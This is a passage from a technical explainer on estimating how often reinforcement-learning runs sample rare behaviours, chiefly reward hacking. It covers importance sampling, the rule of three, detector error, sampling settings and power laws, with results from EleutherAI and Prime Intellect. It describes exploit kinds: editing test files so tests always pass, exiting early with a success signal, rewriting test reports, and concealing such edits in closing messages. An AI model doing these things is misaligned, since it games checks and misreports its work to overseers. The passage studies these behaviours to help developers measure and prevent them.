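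They also tried *importance sampling*, which samples a rare event more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose the model begins its reasoning with a phrase about deceiving the verifier in one rollout in a million, and half of those rollouts lead to exploits. Direct sampling would take about two million rollouts to find one such exploit. Suppose also that a second model writes the phrase in 10% of its samples. The researcher takes 1,000 openings from the second model and lets the original model continue each one. About 100 openings contain the phrase, and about 50 of these lead to exploits. The researcher weights each exploit by the opening's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second model, which here is 10^(−6)/0.1 = 10^(−5). The estimate is 50 × 10^(−5)/1,000, or 5 × 10^(−7), which is the correct rate for exploits that begin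 this way.

In general, if the second model draws m openings z_i with probabilities Q(z_i), and E_i is 1 when the continuation is an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{P(z_i \mid x)}{Q(z_i \mid x)}$$

The estimate is correct on average if the second model can produce every opening the original model can, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose ordinary openings, which don't mention the verifier, also lead to an exploit 3 times in 10,000. Nearly all of the original model's rollouts begin with ordinary openings, so the true rate is about 3 × 10^(−4). If the second model almost never writes an ordinary opening, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no exploit that began with one, and the estimate will stay near 5 × 10^(−7). Very occasionally, a sample will contain such an exploit and give it an enormous weight, which makes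 the estimate correct on average.

For its second model, EleutherAI trained another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits with no reasoning before them. When this "donor" model reasoned before answering, it still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it intended to. EleutherAI used the first words of this reasoning as the openings. The table compares the resulting estimates with the rates from direct sampling.

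| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^-9 | 2.9 × 10^-4 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-3 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-3 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-2 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the measured rate rose. The last three estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. According to EleutherAI, the early estimates typically depended on one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. The method came reasonably close to the measured rate only when exploits were common enough to count directly.

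At the first checkpoint, the donor's 100-word openings had an average log-probability of −145.9, or a probability of about 10^(−63), and 18.6% of attempts that started from them ended in an exploit. It would take about 10^60 different openings like these to account for the measured rate of 2.9 × 10^(−4). The 100-word openings that EleutherAI had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write were far less probable, with an average log-probability of −327.9, or about 10^(−142), and only 0.9% of attempts that started from them ended in an exploit.

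The researchers found the main cause of the underestimates by searching the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". None of these words appeared in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Early in training, the model mostly reasoned in an ordinary way and happened to write code that passed the flawed verifier. EleutherAI said these exploits looked "accidental". The openings, however, had started the model on deliberate exploitation. A word search can miss deliberate exploits described in other terms, but most of the early exploits evidently arose in another way.

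The estimate was thus closer to the rate of deliberate exploits than to the rate of all exploits. Results for four of the more complicated kinds of exploit give some support to this reading. Direct sampling first found these exploits at checkpoint 25, when the estimate was 8.1 × 10^(−4) and the measured rate was 9.9 × 10^(−4). This agreement could be luck, though, and at checkpoint 44 the estimate was again about five times too low.

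The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which kinds of exploit would exceed a rate of 10% later in training. It measured success by the chance that a kind that exceeded 10% received a higher score than one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. With the donor's openings, the result was 0.90 for the earliest checkpoints and 1.00 for slightly later ones. However, there were only 16 cases, and most of those that did not exceed 10% came from models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI considered the task much easier than forecasting exploits within a single reinforcement learning run.

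The measured rates also have limits as evidence about reinforcement learning. The model learned from written examples, so no exploit had to appear in a rollout before training could reinforce it. The direct rate at the first checkpoint is also rough, since it rests on only two exploits. (Two in about 10,000 attempts would be 2.0 × 10^(−4), so the published figures don't match exactly.)

The hints matter even more. One of those two exploits was to write a phrase that made the verifier skip its tests. A model that had not seen the phrase in the prompt would be very unlikely to write it, just as with the eight-token password. Instructions can also change the rate considerably. In a related study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B on exploits and tested them on unfamiliar kinds. Both found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b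 still exploited in about 25% of cases, but Qwen in fewer than 5%.

### Treating an improbable example as proof that a behavior is unreachable

The probability of one exact trajectory can be far lower than the probability of a behavior, because many different trajectories can contain the same behavior. Suppose a developer writes out one edit of the test file and finds that the policy gives it a probability of 10^(−130). In 5.3 million rollouts, the expected number of occurrences of that exact edit is about 10^(−123), but the run may still contain other edits of the test file. Concluding from this number that the behavior will never occur is a mistake, and the same reasoning would wrongly rule out a correct solution or even an output that the policy has just produced.

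The example establishes only a lower bound on the class's probability, since a class is at least as probable as any one of its members. A bound of 10^(−130) is useless in practice, and even a million different edits with the same probability would raise it only to 10^(−124).

The probability of specific examples may be unreliable even as a relative measure of how probable a behavior is. EleutherAI calculated the log-probability of example exploits placed directly after the prompt and used it to predict which kinds of exploit would become common. The predictions scored 0.50 with the earliest checkpoints and 0.45 with slightly later ones, no better than guessing. The examples contained no reasoning, which may have made them especially unrepresentative of what the model wrote.

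To argue that a behavior is too rare for training to sample, a developer needs an upper bound on the probability of the whole class. The developer can sample many rollouts and count how many show the behavior, which only works for rates high enough for the sample to detect, or identify an improbable element that every member of the class must contain.

### Treating a broad class as proof that a narrow behavior is reachable

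The opposite mistake is to measure how often a common behavior occurs, such as touching the test file, and conclude that training will also sample a much more specific one, such as disabling the tests and hiding the change. Each class in the table below is a subset of the one above it. The table uses illustrative rates and a run with 50,000 relevant rollouts.

| Behavior class | Share of the class above | Base rate | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
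|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens or changes the test file | – | 10% | 5,000 | >99.99% |
| Changes the test file | 10% | 1% | 500 | >99.99% |
| Changes it so that the tests pass whatever the function does | 10% | 0.1% | 50 | >99.99% |
| Does this and conceals it in the closing message | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

The base rate of a broad class of behaviors is an upper bound on the base rate of any class inside it. Here the developer would see the test file opened thousands of times, but the run would have less than a 5% chance of containing even one concealed edit. Using the broad class's 10% base rate for concealment would overstate it by a factor of 100,000. To estimate the rate of concealment from the broad rate, the developer must also know what share of the trajectories that touch the file include a concealed edit, which can't be learned by counting how often the model touches the file.

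The class that matters for learning is the set of rollouts in which the behavior earns reward. Opening the test file to see what the function should return is sensible programming and earns nothing by itself. Many changes to the file also earn nothing, for instance because they add a test that the function fails. Of the 5,000 rollouts in the example that open or change the file, only the 50 that make the tests pass regardless of what the function does could teach the policy this exploit. Some of the others may earn reward because the model also repaired the function, but that reward reinforces the repair as much as anything the model did to the file.

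The rewarded class depends on what the reward function checks. If it checks only whether the tests pass, open and concealed edits earn the same reward, and nearly all 50 of the rewarded edits will be open ones. Such a run might well teach the policy to edit tests, but would give it no particular reason to hide the edits. If the developer adds a check that gives zero reward whenever the policy admits the edit in its closing message, the rewarded class shrinks to the last row of the table, and the expected number of rewarded hits falls from 50 to 0.05. These figures are for the starting policy; one that had already learned to edit tests openly would need fewer unlikely steps to produce a concealed edit.

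Such a reward function also gives an accidental exploit the same score as a deliberate one. A developer who estimates only the rate of rollouts in which the model plans to cheat will therefore leave out accidental exploits that training can reinforce. Most of the exploits at EleutherAI's early checkpoints were accidental.

### The probability of any exploit

A task can usually be exploited in more than one way. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes programming environments deliberately left open to three exploits. The model's code could return an object that counts as equal to anything, including the expected answer, end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, or add a settings file that rewrites the test report to show "passed". These exploits have little code in common, but any of them can earn the reward.

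If no rollout belongs to more than one exploit class, the probability of some exploit is the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{some exploit}) = P(C_1) + P(C_2) + \dots + P(C_K)$$

When a rollout uses two exploits, the developer can count it only under the first one that would have earned the reward. Otherwise, adding the rates of the classes counts some rollouts twice and overstates the total. The probability that a rollout uses at least one exploit always lies between the rate of the most common class and the sum of all the rates.

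The total probability of a class of behaviors can be large even when each behavior in it is rare. Suppose a task allows 200 kinds of exploit, each with a base rate of one in 100,000. In a run of 50,000 relevant rollouts, each kind has 0.5 expected hits and a 39% chance of appearing. Together the 200 kinds have a base rate of 0.2% and 100 expected hits, so the run is practically certain to contain an exploit, although nobody could predict which kind. A developer who checks the three best-known kinds and finds each acceptably rare has accounted for only 1.5% of the combined base rate.

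Real exploit rates are unlikely to be so even. EleutherAI saw one exploit of each of two kinds at its first checkpoint, and none of four other kinds until checkpoint 25 or later. When rates are this uneven, a few easy exploits make up nearly all of the sum, and adding many elaborate ones hardly changes it.

The sum gives the chance that some exploit appears, but it can overstate how much reinforcement any single exploit receives. In the example, 100 hits spread over 200 kinds average half a hit per kind. Most kinds therefore get little or no reinforcement if rewarding one makes only that kind more likely, whereas all 100 hits reinforce the same tendency if rewarding one makes exploits in general more likely. EleutherAI's fine-tuned model used kinds of exploit absent from its training examples, which favors the second possibility. However, it had learned from hundreds of written exploits,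 and the test prompts contained hints.

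## Measuring the base rate, and what happens when it varies

The direct way to measure a base rate is to sample rollouts from the starting policy, run a *detector* on each one and count the hits. A detector is any procedure for deciding whether a rollout belongs to the behavior class, such as running a script that compares the test file before and after the rollout, or having a person read the transcript. If c of the n sampled rollouts are hits, the estimate of the base rate p is c/n. This estimate is correct on average, but for a rare behavior c is usually 0, 1 or 2, and counts that small are compatible with very different values of p.

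### What a sample without hits can exclude

Suppose a developer samples n rollouts and finds no hits. The chance of this result is (1−p)^n, which falls as p grows. To find the value of p at which it drops to 5%, set it equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If p were higher than 3/n, a sample of n rollouts would have a more than 95% chance of containing at least one hit. When a sample contains none, statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p, a result called the *rule of three*. Solving the same equation for n instead of p gave the earlier figure of 3/p rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

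The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a feared side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that its origin is unknown and that the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. At n = 30 it gives a limit of 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as n grows. Other confidence levels need a different constant. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the option of using another confidence level for small early studies.

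A developer who samples 4,000 rollouts without a hit can exclude base rates above 3/4,000, or 7.5 × 10^(−4). At that rate, a run of a million relevant rollouts would contain 750 hits on average, and a run of DeepSeek's size would contain about 4,000. These are worst-case figures, since a sample with no hits is also compatible with a base rate of one in a billion, or of zero. If the developer treated the limit as an estimate, the behavior would look more common the fewer samples they took.

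Clean samples can rule out an occurrence in training only if they far outnumber the run's rollouts. If the test is as large as the run, a behavior at the upper limit of 3/n would still be expected to occur three times in the run, with a 95% chance of occurring at least once. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer would need about 58 clean samples for every rollout, or 58 million for a run of a million. A test of a few thousand rollouts can show that a behavior isn't common, but not that a large run will never sample it.

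### Intervals for one or a few hits

When a sample contains hits, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the base rate at which the chance of seeing at least that many hits is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 2.5%. For rare behaviors, the expected number of hits at each end depends almost entirely on the number observed, so one table works for any large sample. Dividing the table's values by the sample size n gives the interval for the base rate p.

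| Hits observed | 95% interval for the expected hits | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Before training a small model, Prime Intellect asked it for stories about an ancient forest and measured how often each of six words appeared. The rates were 0.16% for "Tuesday", 83.59% for "whisper", and 0.31%, 0.47%, 1.56% and 7.81% for the other four. Prime Intellect did not state how many stories it sampled, but all six rates match counts out of 640 (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). That sample size is plausible because it equals five batches of 128, the batch size in the company's training runs. The rate for "Tuesday" therefore appears to come from a single story, though this is inferred from rounded percentages, and two appearances in 1,280 stories would fit equally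 well.

With one hit in 640, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%. An unchanged policy would produce on average about 20 hits over the training run's 12,800 rollouts at the measured rate, 0.5 at the lower end of the interval, and about 110 at the upper end. The chance of at least one hit would be 40% at the lower end and nearly 100% at the other two rates. If the true count was two in 1,280, the interval narrows to between 0.02% and 0.56%.

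Prime Intellect's choice of words may also have raised the measured rate. It chose them by trial and error to cover a range from common to rare. In a sample of 640, the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.16%. A word with a true rate of 0.01% would usually not appear at all, but if it did, it would enter the table with a rate at least sixteen times too high. Anyone who looks through many rare behaviors and reports those that occurred once will overstate their rates in the same way.

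EleutherAI's direct measurement at its first checkpoint found two exploits, which gives an interval for the exploit rate from 2.4 × 10^(−5) to 7.2 × 10^(−4). Even the lower end is about 8,000 times the importance-sampling estimate for the same checkpoint, so two exploits are enough to show that the estimate is too low.

### What the detector counts

A detector can miss real hits and flag rollouts that aren't hits. If it finds a share s of the real hits and wrongly flags a share f of the other rollouts, the share it flags is

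$$sp + f(1-p)$$

When the detector flags nothing, the rule of three limits sp, not p. If the detector finds half of the hits, the upper limit on p after 4,000 samples with no flags doubles to 1.5 × 10^(−3). If it never recognizes a certain kind of exploit, s is zero for that kind, and the samples set no limit on how often it occurs. EleutherAI's word search missed most of the exploits at an early checkpoint, so it would have been a poor detector.

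False alarms matter more as the behavior gets rarer. With a base rate of one in 100,000 and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a detector that catches every real case would flag about 1,010 of every million rollouts, and only ten would be real. A person can read the flagged rollouts and remove the false alarms. Finding the real cases that a detector missed is harder, because it means searching the much larger set of rollouts it didn't flag.

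*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives similar advice about medical trials that report no harm: readers should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Length matters for rollouts too. If a model edits the test file only after several repairs have failed, a test that stops each rollout after 2,000 tokens will find fewer edits than a training run that allows 20,000.

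Prime Intellect avoided most of these problems by choosing a hack that a simple program can detect by checking whether a story contains a particular word. The definition of a match can still matter. A forest story might mention a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and a program that counts only the separate word "copper" would give a lower rate than one that counts every string containing it. The detector should use the same definition as the reward function.

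### Prompts and sampling settings

The base rate depends on the prompt as well as the model's weights. "Whisper" appeared in most of the forest stories and "Tuesday" in almost none, but the same model would presumably write "Tuesday" far more often in a weekly timetable. Instructions also have a large effect. EleutherAI's Qwen model rarely found exploits unless the prompt told it to look. Prime Intellect found that a small model began using a secretly rewarded metal word sooner if the prompt told it not to write about metals. But Prime Intellect measured how fast the word spread in training, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction raised the base rate. A developer who wants the base rate for a training run should sample with the exact prompts of that run.

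The *temperature* T controls how strongly the sampler favors probable tokens. If the model gives token i the probability P(i) at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

$$P_T(i) = \frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, and the second leads it to edit the test file. The table gives the chance of the second token.

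| Temperature | Chance of the rare token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% |

Halving the temperature makes this token a thousand times rarer. A developer who tested 4,000 rollouts at a temperature of 0.5 would expect 0.004 hits, but would then see about 50 in 50,000 training rollouts at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature can make a whole class of behavior either rarer or more common. It suppresses behaviors that start with an unlikely choice, but raises the rate of those that start with the model's most likely choice. A high temperature can also make a working exploit rarer, because the model is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long piece of code.

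Nucleus sampling, also called *top-p* sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. (The p is a threshold, unrelated to the base rate.) If five possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the threshold is 95%, the sampler keeps the first three, which add up to 96%. It then divides their probabilities by 0.96, so that they add up to 100%, and sets the other two to zero.

Every trajectory that needs one of the removed tokens at that point has probability zero. If every trajectory in a behavior class has probability zero, then p = 0 and the chance of an occurrence is 1−(1−0)^N = 0, no matter how large N is. This is the only case in which sampling excludes a behavior, and the exclusion applies only at that threshold. Finding no occurrences in a test at 95% is therefore no evidence about trajectories that use the removed tokens in a run that samples from the full distribution.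 The exclusion may also be temporary, because training on other rollouts changes the model's probabilities, and a token that was below the cutoff at the first step can rise above it later.

### Counting only relevant rollouts

A rollout in which the behavior is impossible adds nothing to the chance that the behavior occurs, so N should count only the rollouts in which it could happen. The base rate must then refer to the same rollouts.

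In the earlier example of a run of DeepSeek's size, where the model can write to the test file in 1% of the tasks, about 53,000 of the 5.3 million rollouts are relevant. If the base rate on those tasks is 10^(−4), the expected number of hits is 53,000 × 10^(−4), or 5.3. The rate averaged over all tasks is 10^(−6), and multiplying it by all 5.3 million rollouts also gives 5.3. Mixing the two conventions gives wrong answers. Multiplying the relevant rate by all the rollouts gives 530 expected hits, and multiplying the overall rate by only the relevant rollouts gives 0.053. With the second mistake, the calculated chance of at least one hit is 5% instead of 99.5%.

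The same distinction applies to the test before training. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups of patients, with n as the size of the subgroup. If a developer draws 4,000 test rollouts from the ordinary mix of tasks, only about 40 come from tasks with a writable test file. If the behavior never appears, the upper bound on its base rate in those tasks is 3/40, or 7.5%, which is a hundred times the 0.075% bound calculated from all 4,000 rollouts. The developer can fix this by deliberately sampling the relevant tasks, provided it knows which tasks they are.

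### Base rates that differ between prompts

Even among relevant prompts, the behavior may be likely on some and almost absent on others. If prompt i has a base rate of p_i and the run samples it n_i times, the chance of at least one occurrence is

$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i}$$

When all the n_i are equal, the chance of at least one hit is never lower than the chance calculated from the average base rate. This is because ln(1−p) curves downward, so the average of ln(1−p_i) is at most the value of ln(1−p) at the average p. The true chance of no hits is therefore at most the chance calculated from the average. If the n_i differ, the same result holds when the average weights each prompt by its number of rollouts.

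Using the average base rate usually introduces only a small error. Suppose a run samples 100 prompts ten times each, and the behavior has a 10% chance on one prompt and no chance on the others. The average base rate is 0.1%, which implies a 63.2% chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 rollouts. The correct figure is 1−0.9^10, or 65.1%. If the chance p_i is small on every prompt, the probability of no occurrences is close to e^(−Σn_i p_i), where n_i is the number of times prompt i is sampled. This approximation depends only on the expected total number of occurrences.

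An unweighted average can give a very inaccurate estimate when the run samples some prompts much more than others. If a developer dropped the one vulnerable prompt after two rollouts, the chance of an occurrence would be 19%, however many rollouts the other prompts received.

Variation between prompts has a larger effect on where the hits fall. Suppose a run has 10,000 prompts, sixteen rollouts per prompt, and an average base rate of 0.1%, which gives 160 hits on average. If every prompt has the same rate, the hits are spread over about 159 groups, and only about one group contains two or more. If instead 1% of the prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, the hits fall in about 81 groups, and about 49 of these contain at least two. The expected number of hits is the same, but in the second case the update usually compares a rewarded hit with a group that contains other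 hits.

Variation in the base rate across prompts can also make the measurement misleading, because the rule of three assumes that samples are independent draws from the prompts the developer cares about. Suppose 1% of prompts have a base rate of 10% and the rest have none, and the developer takes 100 attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen prompts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts can produce the behavior. The developer would then see no hits, and the rule of three with n = 10,000 would put p below 0.03%, although the true average is 0.1%. One attempt at each of 10,000 prompts would use the same number of samples but produce ten hits on average, and almost never zero.

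### One base rate that is unknown

When p is uncertain, the chance of an occurrence should be calculated for each possible value of p and then averaged, weighting each value by its probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the base rate is 10^(−3) in every relevant rollout, and that otherwise the behavior is impossible. The chance that a million rollouts contain the behavior is then 1%, because the behavior is practically certain to occur if the rate is 10^(−3) and never occurs if the rate is zero. Putting the average rate, 10^(−5), into the formula gives ten expected hits and overstates the chance of an occurrence as 99.995%.

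The average value of p gives the right expected number of hits, since a 1% chance of 1,000 hits is ten hits on average. It fails for the chance of at least one hit because additional hits in the same run can't raise a chance that is already near 100%. The value of 1−(1−p)^N rises more slowly as p increases, so averaging p before using the formula gives a chance that is too high or, at best, correct. Calculating the chance for each possible value of p and then averaging those chances, weighted by how likely each value is, gives the correct result.

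This error goes in the opposite direction from the one for prompts. A run with varied prompts samples all of their base rates, so the chance of missing the behavior entirely is the product of the chances of missing it on each prompt. When a developer is uncertain about the base rate, only one of the possible rates is real, and more rollouts can't sample the others. Repeating the run doesn't help either, because if the first million rollouts in this example contain no hits, the rate is almost certainly zero and the next million will have none either.

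How to average depends on what the developer believed before the test, and when the test finds no hits this can decide the answer. Take 4,000 clean samples followed by a run of a million relevant rollouts. A developer who began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely would calculate the chance of no hits in N further rollouts as

$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}$$

which is about 0.4%, leaving a 99.6% chance of an occurrence. But this starting belief gives only a 0.1% chance to all base rates below one in a thousand, which is a strange assumption about a behavior that the developer expects to be rare. If the developer instead treats every power of ten between 10^(−9) and 10^(−2) as equally likely, the same data give a 47% chance. And in the example with a 1% chance of a base rate of 10^(−3), 4,000 clean samples lower the chance of an occurrence from 1% to about 0.02%. All three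 developers have the same evidence, and the rule of three gives each of them the same upper limit.

### A base rate that changes during training

The base rate also drifts as training changes the policy. If step t samples n_t relevant rollouts from a policy with base rate p_t, the chance of at least one occurrence is

$$1-\prod_t (1-p_t)^{n_t}$$

Here p_t is the rate at step t if no hit has occurred yet. The first hit can change later rates, but that does not affect whether a first hit occurs.

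In a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step, a behavior whose rate stays at one in 100,000 has an expected count of 0.51 and a 40% chance of occurring at least once. If the rate starts there but halves every 20 steps, the expected count falls to 0.075 and the chance to 7%. If it doubles every 20 steps, the rate reaches about 1% by the end of the run, and the expected count is about 74. All three cases start at the same rate, so a measurement before training can't distinguish them.

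A behavior's rate can change even when nothing rewards that behavior. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, apparently because the model had switched to a different style of story. A developer can track such changes by saving the policy at intervals and measuring p again, though each measurement has the same limitations as the first. If the behavior never appears in 2,000 rollouts at each of ten checkpoints, each checkpoint has its own upper limit of 0.15%. The results can be pooled into a single limit only if the rate has stayed constant.

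### The power law of repeated sampling

Measurements of repeated attempts suggest that success rates can vary enormously between prompts. If each attempt at problem i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p_i)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But the average failure rate over a whole benchmark often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains how both can be true. The researchers used existing records of repeated attempts by Pythia models, a family of open language models, at 128 mathematics problems, and of attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models with 159 harmful prompts. Failure fell exponentially on each individual problem, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over problems fitted the curve

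$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

When few problems remain unsolved, the left side almost equals the unsolved share. The exponent b for the mathematics problems rose from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest.

According to the fitted curve, the largest model solves about 1.6% of the problems with one attempt each, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. If every problem had a success rate of 1.6%, 100 attempts would solve about 81% of them, and 1,000 would solve practically all. Actual progress is slower because some problems have very low success rates. These make up most of what remains after the easier problems are solved, and each further increase in the number of attempts solves only some of them.

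A *beta distribution* makes this exact. It describes how the success rates spread between 0 and 1, with the density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. When α is below 1, the density is highest near p = 0, so many problems have very small success rates. To find the average failure rate after k attempts, multiply (1−p)^k by the density and integrate. The powers of 1−p combine, and the result is another beta integral:

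$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't integers. For large k, the last fraction approaches k^(−α), and the average failure rate becomes

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

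A simpler argument gives the same exponent. After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with success rates well above 1/k and few of those well below it, so the share still unsolved is roughly the share with success rates below 1/k. That share is proportional to the integral of p^(α−1) from 0 to 1/k, which is proportional to k^(−α).

The table compares a benchmark in which α = 0.3 and β = 1 with one in which every problem has a success rate of 23%, the average for the first benchmark.

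| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, equal success rates | Unsolved, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44% |
| 100 | <0.0001% | 22% |
| 1,000 | <0.0001% | 11% |
| 10,000 | <0.0001% | 5.7% |

With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. The beta integral also applies to an unknown base rate, because in both cases we average the chance of failure over possible values of p. With α = 1 and β = n+1, it gives the result for a developer who started with a uniform belief about p and then saw n clean samples.

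*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that any distribution of success rates with a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, beta or not, produces a power law with exponent b. It also proves that, under mild conditions, a power law requires such a density. Jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B support this explanation. Every prompt succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there was no large group of prompts with tiny success rates, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

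In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had derived the same kind of law from a beta distribution and found exponents of around 0.35 for several models on coding and mathematics tasks. He also showed that a similar curve can arise without differences between problems, if each new attempt is less independent of the earlier ones. In one version of this model, 1,000 attempts count as only about 7.5 independent ones. The average curve alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. However, the decline on individual problems is exponential and the sampler draws each attempt independently, and both facts favor differences in difficulty.

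### What the power law implies for a training run

The power law describes the share of prompts on which a behavior has appeared, not the chance that it has appeared anywhere. Suppose the success rates in the table belonged to 1,000 training prompts, each with 26 rollouts. About a third of the prompts would have no hit, but the chance that all 1,000 had none would be effectively zero. The chance of a first occurrence depends mostly on the prompts with high rates, while the prompts with tiny rates determine how many never produce one. A run can therefore find its first exploit quickly even when the average failure rate declines slowly.

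The law would matter more for a list of possible exploits. If their base rates had a similar distribution, with an exponent of 0.3, making a run ten times as long would only halve the number of kinds left unsampled. It is an open question whether exploit rates have such a distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* suggests that the pattern in benchmarks may arise partly because their creators deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and partly from selection, since power laws attract researchers' attention.

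Meir and colleagues extended the result to a fixed budget of attempts shared among many problems. If a model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, and the exponent is below 1, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite. The number of solved problems then grows only as a power of the budget, so with an exponent of 0.35, doubling the budget gives about 27% more solved problems. If the model instead moves to another problem after each failure, the number of solved problems grows steadily while many unsolved problems remain. A training run that gives every prompt a fixed number of rollouts also never gets stuck on one impossible prompt.

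### Forecasting from a limited sample

One could try to forecast the results of a large sample from the distribution of success rates measured in a much smaller one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proposed doing this by sorting the measured success rates into bins and fitting a distribution to the number of problems in each bin. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, found that this method is biased. On simulated problems with uniformly distributed success rates, the fitted distribution contained too many problems with very small rates. On real benchmarks, the method's forecasts of success after many attempts were consistently too low. If the behavior is harmful, forecasts that are too low make the model look safer than it is.

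Their replacement fits the beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. If problem i has b_i attempts, the probability of s_i successes is

$$\binom{b_i}{s_i}\frac{B(s_i+\alpha,\;b_i-s_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

and the fit chooses the α and β that make all the observed counts most probable. A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, because the formula takes account of how many attempts failed. Kazdan and colleagues also gave the next attempt to whichever problem had the fewest successes so far. This spends most of the budget on hard problems, where the distribution is least certain. A developer who samples this way can't use the overall share of hits as the base rate, since the sample no longer has the same mix of prompts as the training run.

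Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking benchmarks with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, and its forecasts were generally closest to the recorded results. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of k and pass@k, a common alternative, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also noted that the success rate may not follow a power law on every dataset, and that where it does, it does so only at large k. A small sample can therefore show a steep early decline in failures and miss the slower decline that follows.

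Their method still assumes that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution. If they don't, more data will not correct the forecast. They also made 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check success rates below about 10^(−4). A behavior with a rate of 10^(−6) would still occur about five times on average in a run of DeepSeek's size, if it were possible in every rollout.

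## What one rewarded hit does to the policy

A run can sample an exploit without the policy learning it. The effect of a hit depends on what the other rollouts in its group earned, how far the update carries over to similar rollouts, and how later updates change the policy before the next hit.

### The advantage of a lone success

Take the group of sixteen in which fifteen rollouts fail to repair the function and one edits the tests. The mean reward is 1/16, so the hit lies 15/16 above the mean and each failure lies 1/16 below it. The variance is (1/16)(15/16), and its square root, the standard deviation, is √15/16, or about 0.24. The advantage of the hit is therefore

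$$A = \frac{15/16}{\sqrt{15}/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

In a group of G rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of √(G−1), and each failure has −1/√(G−1). Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G−1 instead of G, so the lone success gets (G−1)/√G, or 3.75 in a group of sixteen. *SPPO* (2026) notes that the two versions converge as groups grow.

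If a share q of the group earns the reward, the same calculation gives

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

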